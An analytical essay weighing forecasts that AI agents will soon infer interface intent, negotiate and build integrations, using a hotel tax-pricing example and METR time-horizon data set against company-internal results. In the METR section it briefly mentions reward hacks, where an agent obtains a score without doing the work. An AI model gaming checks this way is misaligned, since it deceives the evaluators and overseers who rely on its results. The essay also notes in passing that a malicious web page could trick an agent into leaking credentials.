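# Forecasting autonomous software agents from trends in few-shot learning, long context and tool use

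## The three trends, the three abilities and the kinds of claim made about them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece (a token) at a time. A software agent is a language model that another program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, until it stops. Since 2020 language models have become better at learning tasks from a few examples, taking in long inputs and operating other software. Some researchers forecast from these trends that agents will soon do three harder things without a human engineer: work out what an unfamiliar piece of software is for, agree terms with other agents, and connect systems that nobody designed to work together.

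### Prompts, examples and context windows

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a model. It does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed that a prompt can still give a model a new task. They put some solved cases in the prompt, such as English sentences with their French translations, then added one unsolved case and let the model continue the pattern. This is called few-shot learning. Fine-tuning, the usual method at the time, changed the weights and typically needed thousands of labelled examples or more for each task.

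It was unclear even then whether "learning" was the right word. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples or recognises one from its training. The difference hardly matters for translation, but it could matter a great deal for a company's private booking software, which may not appear in any training text.

The examples have to fit inside the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, enough for roughly 10 to 100 examples. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's live documentation for its Claude models, lists a window of one million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models. Instructions, the conversation so far, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output all count towards the limit, so an agent on a long job fills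 its window partly with its own history. Anthropic also warns that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. The effective context, the length over which a model still uses the information reliably, is therefore often shorter than the window.

### How an agent operates other software

An application programming interface (API) is a set of operations that one program offers to others, such as "list free rooms" or "create a booking". A schema declares the structure of the data those operations accept and return, including the names of the fields, their types, and which ones a caller must fill in. A schema can establish that a price is a number, but what the price includes is usually explained in text for human readers, if at all.

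Tool use means that a model issues structured calls to outside software and acts on what comes back. Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle for tools that a developer supplies:

1. The developer's program sends the model a request and a list of tools, each with a schema.
2. The model produces a call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments for it.
3. The program carries out the operation, since the model cannot run anything itself.
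4. The program sends back the result together with the conversation so far.
5. The model produces another call or a final answer, and the cycle repeats until the calls stop.

The harness is the program that supplies the tools, the instructions and this loop. The model doesn't receive the code behind a tool, only the schema and the results, but it may also retain a lot about the tool from training. For a few common jobs, such as editing files, Anthropic trains Claude on the exact schemas it publishes, and reports that Claude calls those tools more reliably than equivalent custom tools. So a good record with familiar tools probably overstates how well an agent will do with unfamiliar ones.

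Two systems rarely use the same names and structures, so connecting them usually takes an adapter, which is code that converts one system's data or calls into the other's. An integration is software that lets the two systems exchange data or trigger each other's functions correctly, and keep doing so. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2026) distinguish syntactic interoperability, which requires agreement on formats and protocols, from semantic interoperability, which requires both systems to interpret the data in the same way.

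The trends have a short history. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) used one to six worked examples to prompt Google's PaLM-540B to alternate written reasoning with actions such as a Wikipedia search. *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, February 2023) trained the small model GPT-J to insert its own calls to a calculator, a calendar, a search engine and other tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (November 2024) offered one open standard in place of a custom connector for each data source. GPT-3, PaLM and GPT-J have long been superseded, so their scores are no guide to current models.

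### A room price that goes wrong without an error

Suppose a hotel keeps its reservations in Cloudbeds, a hotel management system, and an agent has to link it to a travel agency that uses Booking.com's price format. Cloudbeds' *ota build to us booking format* requires a Rate field for each night of a stay, defined as the price including commission and tax. Booking.com's developer page *Prices (/accommodations)* lists several prices for one room. The "base" price excludes value added tax (VAT) and all other extra charges. The "book" price is what the traveller must pay to reserve the room. The "total" is everything the traveller will definitely pay. In the page's worked example, the base price is £153.40, VAT at 9% adds £13.81, and the book price is £167.21.

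Now the agent writes an adapter that copies base into Rate. Both fields hold an amount of money, both names suggest an ordinary room price, and the value has the right type. For a one-night stay, the hotel records £153.40 as the price with tax included, when the correct figure is £167.21. Every room is priced about 8% too low, and no error appears. Checking the sums would not help much, because the room prices in Cloudbeds are supposed to add up to the booking's total, and they will if the adapter uses the pre-tax figure throughout.

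A more careful agent might pick the book price, which is correct for a traveller in the Netherlands and wrong for one in the United States. EU law requires the displayed price to include VAT and American practice leaves it out, so Booking.com changes the figure with the traveller's country:

| Booking.com field | Traveller in the Netherlands | Traveller in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| base | £153.40 | £153.40 |
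| book | £167.21 | £153.40 |
| total | £167.21 | £167.21 |

An agent that tested its adapter only on Dutch bookings would find nothing wrong. Copying the total works in both columns, but the total includes any city tax (£1.53 in a fuller version of the example). Cloudbeds also has a separate list for extra taxes, so an adapter that fills in both the total and the list counts the city tax twice.

Quiet errors like this are common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) define a silent API failure as a response that carries a success status but does not answer the request. In tests published in November 2026, they sent plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name, to 15 public research APIs. Eleven of the 15 failed silently on at least one mistake, and one count came back 691 times too large. The hotel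 case differs because the adapter would be at fault. It would have sent the wrong data, and Cloudbeds would store exactly what it received.

Whether software catches a mistake depends heavily on how the API's publisher expressed the rule. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 219 deliberately altered calls to live commercial services. Excluding calls that the services interpreted correctly anyway, all 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule produced an error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule found only in prose failed silently. The authors have ties to Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, and Monid's validator raised 110 of those 111 errors. The pattern still makes sense, because a validator can enforce only what the schema contains. Google's hotel listings handle this better. A hotel can flag a price as all-inclusive, and under Google's *Taxes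 and Fees Policy* an update with both the flag and a separate tax amount triggers an error, and Google does not save it. The Rate field at Cloudbeds has no such flag.

### Tests that each ability could fail

Interface intent is what an operation or field is for, including the rules that its documentation leaves out. An agent infers it when it acts correctly in cases the documentation does not cover. The tax error above is therefore a failure of careful reading, since both companies document their fields. To test inference instead, an examiner could delete the descriptions and see whether the agent finds out what Rate includes, perhaps through a trial booking, before it sends real ones. The Cloudbeds format already has a gap that could be used as a test. It requires separate counts of adults and children but leaves each agency to set the age at which a child becomes an adult. An agent passes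 if it finds out whether the agency's age limit matches the one the hotel uses for its charges, and fails if it just assumes 18, even if that guess suits most families.

In February 2026, Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues built a test along these lines in *OpaqueToolsBench*. They disguised the names of simple functions, such as fetching the weather or computing a polygon's area, and removed the descriptions, so that a model had to learn what each function did by calling it. This tests an easy kind of inference, because a polygon's area shows up in the first result, whereas a business rule may not show up in any single result. *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a harder case. A coding agent moving an old program to a new system carried over the rules that the code enforced through explicit checks, but missed rules in optional parameters and configuration values,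 including one that blocked users from deleting certain codes.

A fair test must also be possible to pass. Li and colleagues gave twelve models a search field whose description included only one example of its eighteen accepted values, and the models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. Trying synonyms did not help. A human newcomer with the same description would probably have done no better, so in such cases a test should score asking or flagging the doubt as correct.

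Negotiation covers two tasks. Protocol negotiation settles the format and meaning of messages. For example, the hotel's agent and the agency's agent might agree that all prices include tax. Bargaining settles terms where the two sides' interests are partly opposed, such as the agency's commission. In both tasks, the agents pass only if they reach an agreement that both sides can carry out. Suppose they agree that the agency may hold ten rooms for a day, and the agency's agent sends ten bookings with the "tentative" flag. Cloudbeds defines a tentative booking as one that does not yet reduce availability, so no rooms are held despite the agreement, and the hotel can sell all ten to other people.

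Several papers from late 2026 distinguish making a commitment from being able to carry it out. In a simulated trade negotiation, *TradeWar* (2026) contrasts a broad verbal deal, which counts as a success if only the rate of agreement is measured, with narrower terms that the simulation could execute and that closed more than half of an export gap. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (2026) calls a contract valid if it is well formed and the parties have authority to make it now, and feasible if some permitted course of events meets the goal and the binding commitments. A contract can be valid and still impossible to fulfil. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an older idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform it, to agents whose abilities depend on how a developer has deployed them.

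Building a working integration means writing code that passes behavioural checks and keeps working when either side changes. A behavioural check tests whether the code produced the right outcome, not just whether it ran without crashing. For the hotel, a tester would book a room through the agency, once from the Netherlands and once from the United States, and compare the price in the hotel's records with the full price the guest owes. One success is weak evidence, because the link has to be right thousands of times and small error rates add up.

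The examiner then changes something. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) sorts the changes that break an agent's working routines into eight types, including a moved web address, a new login method and an altered schema. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) renames and reorders parameters, rewrites descriptions and adds decoy tools, but it uses invented changes rather than ones from real change logs. A plausible change at Cloudbeds would be the withdrawal of Rate, which the company already calls a legacy field and lists alongside four newer, optional fields that separate prices before and after tax. If Cloudbeds withdrew Rate, the integration would pass only if it still recorded £167.21, either untouched or after the agent repaired it without an engineer. Halting with an error would be much safer than recording £153.40, but the hotel would still be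 without its bookings.

### Three kinds of claim

A demonstrated capability is an ability that someone has observed by testing for it under stated conditions. In September 2026 Li and colleagues demonstrated that models use a service's vocabulary correctly 88 to 91% of the time when the description lists all the accepted values. The claim also includes the condition that the models saw only the three relevant parameters. The researchers set this condition because some models, when shown all twenty, filled in fields whose values they could not know.

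A trend extrapolation is a forecast that a score will continue along its past curve on the same measure. WebArena is a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on websites. Marro and Torr report that scores on it rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, compared with 78.24% for people. A forecast in January 2026 that agents would soon match people on WebArena was a trend extrapolation. Progress might have slowed after that, but running the benchmark again would show whether the forecast was right.

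Other forecasts need a transfer assumption, the premise that progress on one measure brings progress on a different ability. Such assumptions can be sound. Brown and colleagues relied on one when they planned GPT-3. Earlier work suggested that a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly as the model grows, so they thought it plausible that few-shot learning would also improve with size. They then trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, measured few-shot learning directly, and found that it improved with size on most tasks.

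The forecast that agents will connect any two services depends on the assumption that skill at website tasks transfers to integration work, and nobody has yet measured whether it does. Marro and Torr argue for a version of this forecast, in which agents serve as a "universal adapter" between any two digital services. They cite rising scores on WebArena as evidence that a "sufficiently advanced" agent can replicate any computer interaction open to a human. But WebArena scores tasks on websites, not whether £167.21 reaches the hotel's records, whether two agents can carry out what they agreed, or whether an adapter still works after Cloudbeds retires a field. Forecasts from time horizons need a similar assumption before they apply to integrations. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take to do it, that a model is predicted to complete at a set success rate.

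The words "any two" extend the claim further, to private and poorly documented systems that no benchmark has sampled. Marro and Torr concede that agents can invent data mappings and so silently corrupt data, and that schemas omit business rules that human developers would be expected to know. These problems don't make the forecast false, but the phrase "sufficiently advanced" makes it hard to test, because a believer can attribute any failure to an agent that was not advanced enough. A forecast that specified the two systems, the agent, the checks and a date would be testable.

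## The case that current trends lead to these agents

Marro and Torr, in work presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, give three reasons why most digital services do not exchange data with each other. First, engineers have to reconcile two data models, write in the business rules, handle errors, and redo part of the work whenever either side releases a new version, so many possible connections would never repay their cost. Second, large platforms gain from staying closed, because customers who can't take their data elsewhere tend to stay. Third, terms of service often forbid automated access. Marro and Torr argue that agents make the engineering cheap and leave platforms no technical way to stay closed, but the legal obstacle remains.

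### An adapter written on demand

One premise is that agents can translate between data formats. Given two schemas, a model can work out which fields correspond, even where the match is only implied, and write code to convert one into the other. Marro and Torr cite RestGPT (2023), which reads the descriptions of a web API's operations and generates Python code to call them and reshape the response. They also cite Gorilla (2024), which retrieves current documentation before producing a call, so it stays accurate when a specification changes. Both systems ran on models that are now long out of date, which if anything strengthens the argument, since newer models should do better. Marro and Torr conclude, as their first key observation, that agents significantly reduce the technical effort of integrating an API. A company could check this by comparing the cost of the same integration with and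 without an agent.

The saving grows with use because, once an agent has written an adapter, the code can run without the model. Converting the ten-thousandth booking then takes almost no compute.

The other premise is that agents can operate interfaces made for people. Older automation followed fixed scripts and broke when a page changed. An agent reads the page, plans, clicks and checks the result, so a platform can't keep agents out by withholding its API if its website stays open to people. The main evidence is the rise in WebArena scores, with agents completing 9% of the benchmark's website tasks in March 2023 and 72% in January 2026, compared with about 78% for people. Marro and Torr add that every major AI lab released a web agent or an agent browser within 18 months, and that agents are getting better at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out.

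Later results continue in the same direction. In its September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The time per task fell from about 75 minutes to about 40. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

An agent can write code against a service's API, or use the service's website if it has no API. It can therefore supply an adapter between any two services when someone needs one, so that they can exchange data and trigger each other's functions. Marro and Torr call this universal interoperability, and they expect it to reduce weeks of engineering to a handful of prompts.

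The argument needs both premises to hold for the meaning of data as well as its format, and the evidence for meaning is much weaker. RestGPT and Gorilla both work from documentation. Marro and Torr include encoding business rules among the jobs that now take one prompt or a few examples, which seems at odds with their concession that schemas omit such rules. The hotel's agent wouldn't avoid the tax error by using the website either. If it read room prices on Booking.com as an American traveller, it would presumably see £153.40 and copy the error into the hotel's records.

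Marro and Torr acknowledge that universal interoperability carries risks. They cite Lisanne Bainbridge's observation, in her 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", that people who only monitor a process become less able to step in when it fails. They also warn that a malicious web page could trick an agent into disclosing credentials.

Their second key observation is about what a "sufficiently advanced" agent can do, so no failed test can refute it. It also gives no date. Turning it into a forecast requires specifying how advanced an agent must be and how fast agents are approaching that level.

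### From human working time to a time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a measure that could supply both numbers. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), Kwa, West and colleagues rated tasks by how long they take skilled people, then estimated the task length at which each AI model would succeed half the time.

The study began with 170 tasks, nearly all from software work. Sixty-six take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours, and seven are research engineering problems of about eight hours each. A program scores every answer. One 56-minute task is close to writing an adapter, since the agent must write a script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from example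 files.

Next, METR timed people on the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR keeps its estimates, describes the people as professionals with about five years of relevant experience. They knew nothing about the particular project beforehand, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to make fixes to METR's own code than the people who maintained it. On work like that, an agent with a two-hour horizon would match roughly 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time.

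The agents then attempt the same tasks. METR now runs each task six times and checks for reward hacks, in which an agent gets the score without doing the work. For each model, the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that chance is one half, so the horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

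The success rate falls gradually as tasks lengthen past $h$. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of about 0.86. With that slope, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 5.4 hours. It would also complete about 17% of 167-hour tasks, if the curve still held at that length.

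The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, not the chance on each one. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and has since replaced, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 13 models, released between 2019 and 2025, against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points fell close to a straight line, which means that the horizon grew exponentially, doubling about every seven months. Linear growth and hyperbolic growth, which speeds up faster than an exponential, both fitted much worse. The best model of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

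Kwa and colleagues also tested how robust their result was. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones, with no sign of a plateau. Growth was also exponential on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of coding problems, with an even shorter doubling time. The messiness result is probably the best single piece of evidence for extrapolating the trend, because if harder conditions lower the horizon without slowing its growth, they delay a forecast rather than overturn it. Kwa and colleagues still did not rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks needed to automate software jobs.

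### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision published in January 2026, enlarged the set to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The estimated doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, though METR had to reuse its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024.

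Much of that change came from the choice of tasks. The new set cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model measured, was 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729.

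By then, models were becoming too capable for the tasks to measure well. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The November 2026 update added the harder tasks that the scale had lacked. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on these tasks, which have checkable answers. The best models reached horizons of up to 27 hours, a little over three working days, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

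The doubling time may have been about 3.6 months for nearly three years, rather than dropping suddenly from seven. The seven-month figure is an average that goes back to 2019, and the original task set already gave 109 days, or about 3.6 months, for models released since 2024. The doubling time also seems more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, made changes that shifted horizons by a factor of up to 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%. However, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that some tenfold increases in horizon are much easier than others.

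Kinniment and colleagues also gave models tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers graded the designs. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's rating of models on evaluation design still rose over the year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

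These tests may matter more than the 27 hours for an agent that has to guess what an undocumented field is for. Training by trial and error works best where a program can check the answer immediately, and coding and mathematics have gained the most from it. A program can't check an agent's guess about a business rule that nobody has written down.

People who expect continued progress reply that AI can be worse at some kinds of work and still improve at them just as quickly. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check, and argues that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over. Todd cites a benchmark by the nonprofit Redwood Research in which models and experts score more than a thousand conceptual arguments. If the trend since 2023 continued, models would match the experts in the first half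 of 2028. Todd also cites a test of realistic legal work on which GPT-5.4 completed no tasks in March 2026 and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. These are real gains on work that looks much less like coding, but Todd collected most of the examples to support the argument, and GPT-6.2 still failed to complete most of the legal tasks.

### How long until a month of work

Kwa and colleagues used a horizon of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, as a milestone. Getting there from 27 hours takes $\log_2(167/27) \approx 2.6$ doublings, or roughly 9.5 months at the recent pace and 18 months at the older one.

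The starting point matters as well as the pace. The table below counts from November 20, 2026, and adds two harder cases. One requires the agent to succeed 80% of the time and assumes that the fivefold gap Kwa and colleagues measured in 2025 still applies. The other assumes real work is so much harder than METR's tasks that the true horizon is ten times shorter.

| Milestone | Starting horizon | Doublings | Every 3.6 months | Every 7 months |
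|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours at 50% success | 27 hours | 2.6 | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| 167 hours at 80% success | 5.4 hours | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| 167 hours at 50%, true horizon ten times shorter | 2.7 hours | 6.0 | September 2028 | May 2030 |

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that agents would reach a month-long horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Extrapolating from the new starting point gives an earlier date, even at the old pace.

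The bottom row shows why people who trust the trend worry so little about measurement errors. Even a tenfold error shifts the forecast by only about a year at the recent pace and just under two years at the older one. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports even larger gaps, of 33 and 41 times, between projected horizons and those inside OpenAI and Google. But the argument works only if the real horizon grows as fast as the measured one. If it grows more slowly, the gap widens every month and the table no longer applies.

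Marro and Torr describe an ordinary integration as taking weeks of engineering. If METR's time-horizon trend applied to that kind of work, an agent would have about an even chance of completing a typical integration some time in 2027 or 2028. This forecast is much more specific than "sufficiently advanced", and people could test it.

Some forecasters think even 3.6 months is too cautious, because AI now speeds up the research that produces better AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. They all now expect AI systems that are better researchers than any human to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

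### A forecast that looked too low within weeks

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure at the end of the year. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat under 20 hours by December, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster than that trend. Cotra's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th was about 40.

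Within weeks METR estimated that the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, Cotra put little weight on the exact figure, which had a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The raw results were harder to dismiss, because Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, and it solved four reliably. With ten months to go, Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December, and raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

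METR's November figure was 27 hours, which would grow to about 35 by the end of December if it kept doubling every 3.6 months. That is within Cotra's January range and about a third of the revised guess, so the January forecast now looks better than the revision. The comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on new tasks, while Cotra had the older kind in mind. Cotra had also predicted that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to find the true limit. Still, one surprising model apparently led an experienced forecaster to move far from a fairly good estimate.

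Cotra also suggested that very long tasks may not be as hard as their length implies. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the last, but a month-long project often splits into parts that different people can do at the same time. If most large projects can be split this way, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra doubted that this would fully work, because splitting up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

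The hotel's link is a small example of this difficulty. One agent could handle prices and another availability, each with its own tests. But both would need a definition of a tentative booking, and the agent that divided up the work would first have to identify that need.

### What has to carry over

The forecast still needs several transfer assumptions before it reaches agents that link arbitrary systems without an engineer.

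The case assumes that skill at METR's software tasks carries over to integrations. This is the most plausible of its assumptions, because one of those tasks, inferring conversion rules from example files, is already a small integration. But in that task the examples contain the rules, whereas a hotel's Dutch bookings would not reveal how Booking.com prices rooms for Americans. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

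The case also assumes that progress on tasks with automatic checks brings progress on tasks without them. Todd's examples support this assumption, but METR's tests of judgement don't settle it. Separately, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

Reliability has to carry over too. A 50% success rate is quite useful where good tests exist, because the harness can discard a bad adapter and let the agent try again. Retrying helps much less if an agent fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did with a third of the tasks near its horizon. It doesn't help at all if nobody can tell a bad adapter from a good one. METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, but it expects the trend at that level to be similar.

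Finally, the forecast assumes that ability on solo tasks carries over to dealing with another party. METR measures its horizons on self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, but it points out that most jobs involve interacting with other people. An agent with a 167-hour horizon could write all the software linking the hotel to the agency, but its score would not be direct evidence that it could get the agency to agree to a commission.

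## The case that benchmark trends overstate real work

METR's tasks are a stand-in for real work, and until late 2026 forecasters had little real work to compare them with. Then OpenAI and Google published data on how agents handle jobs inside their companies. In November, Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, used the data to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks are badly misleading about both what agents can do now and how fast they are improving. He calculated that, at 80% success, the horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the ratios are 111 and 114.

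### How Naam built the ratios

Each ratio divides a projected horizon by an observed one. METR has not measured every model, so Naam estimates the projected horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Naam converts that score into a METR horizon using the past relationship between the two measures. The conversion adds error because the index can shift when a new model's results change the estimated difficulty of its benchmarks.

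The observed horizon is also an estimate. OpenAI reports success rates for broad ranges of task length, so finding the length at which agents would succeed 80% of the time requires fitting a curve to those rates.

Naam compares projected horizons with company data in two ways. The first uses the projection and the data for the same model, and gives ratios of 33 and 41. The second uses a projected horizon of 26.7 hours for the most advanced models on September 1, 2026, and gives ratios of 133 and 177. These last two ratios imply observed horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

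The larger ratios look too high. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured, 26.7 hours at 50% success, corresponds to only about 5.4 hours at 80%. Using the 80% figure lowers the ratios to about 27 and 36, close to Naam's model-matched 33 and 41. The smaller ratios therefore seem a fair estimate of the gap at 80% success, and they are still very large.

### Which tasks OpenAI counted

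OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents. In October 2026, agents completed without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026).

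Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex inference coding tasks, which involve writing the software that serves a trained model. The coding figure is probably the better guide to integrations because they, like inference software, have to keep working for the systems that depend on them.

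The researchers chose what to delegate, so the tasks are not a random sample of OpenAI's work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains how the company judged tasks between January and July, and the November figures presumably come from a similar method. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI dropped any task whose outcome was uncertain. OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, whereas METR timed people on most of its original tasks.

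These choices could bias the result in either direction. Tasks with uncertain outcomes are probably harder than average to check, so leaving them out may overstate the agents' success rate. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to delegate. But OpenAI had seen researchers delegate more long and high-level tasks during the year, which would lower the success rate.

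Counting only unaided work is a strict standard. In the six months before the September report, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The same report announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, because an agent that can finish a three-day task with some human guidance may still fail most one-day tasks alone.

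Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks were impossible. People have completed most of METR's tasks, but no one has checked in this way that a researcher's requests are possible. If more than one request in five were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on fewer than 80% of them and so would have no 80% horizon.

### Two horizons from the same results

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The success rates OpenAI reported allow a rough check of this. The table below shows the results of fitting METR's S-shaped curve to each month's two rates, with each range of task lengths placed at its geometric midpoint, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

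| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | 2.0 times |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | 2.7 times |
| Fitted horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| Fitted horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure of 16 minutes comes from only two data points, but it is close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. At 50% success, the fitted horizon is 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. That gap is large, but close to the "ten times shorter" case that people who trust the trend already allow for.

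The fitted horizon at 50% success doubled about every five months, which is slower than METR's recent doubling time of 3.6 months but faster than its long-run doubling time of seven. The fitted horizon at 80% success grew by only about 30% in seven months, which fits Naam's claim that the gap is widening.

Some of that slow growth may come from the way the curve is fitted. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, first author of the original time-horizon study, warned that 80% horizons are not fully independent of 50% ones. The curve has only two parameters, so when a model improves on tasks it usually fails, the whole curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall. OpenAI's agents made their largest proportional gains on the longer tasks, a pattern that would flatten the curve. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would show whether agents really improved so little on short work.

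METR's 80% figures have a related weakness. The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) put the best public models' 80%-reliability time horizon at a bit over an hour on METR's older tasks. It argued that this score increasingly depends on niche tasks that reveal little about software engineering in general.

### Code that passes the tests and still gets rejected

One likely cause of the gap is that programs score benchmarks, while people judge real work. METR (2025) compared the two standards on 18 coding tasks given to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model now long out of date. The model's code passed tests written by the projects' maintainers, the people who decide what goes into the software, on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read some of the submissions and found none that a project could have accepted without changes.

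The sample was small, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark on which Kwa and colleagues had also found exponential growth. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 problems and five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

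Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%.

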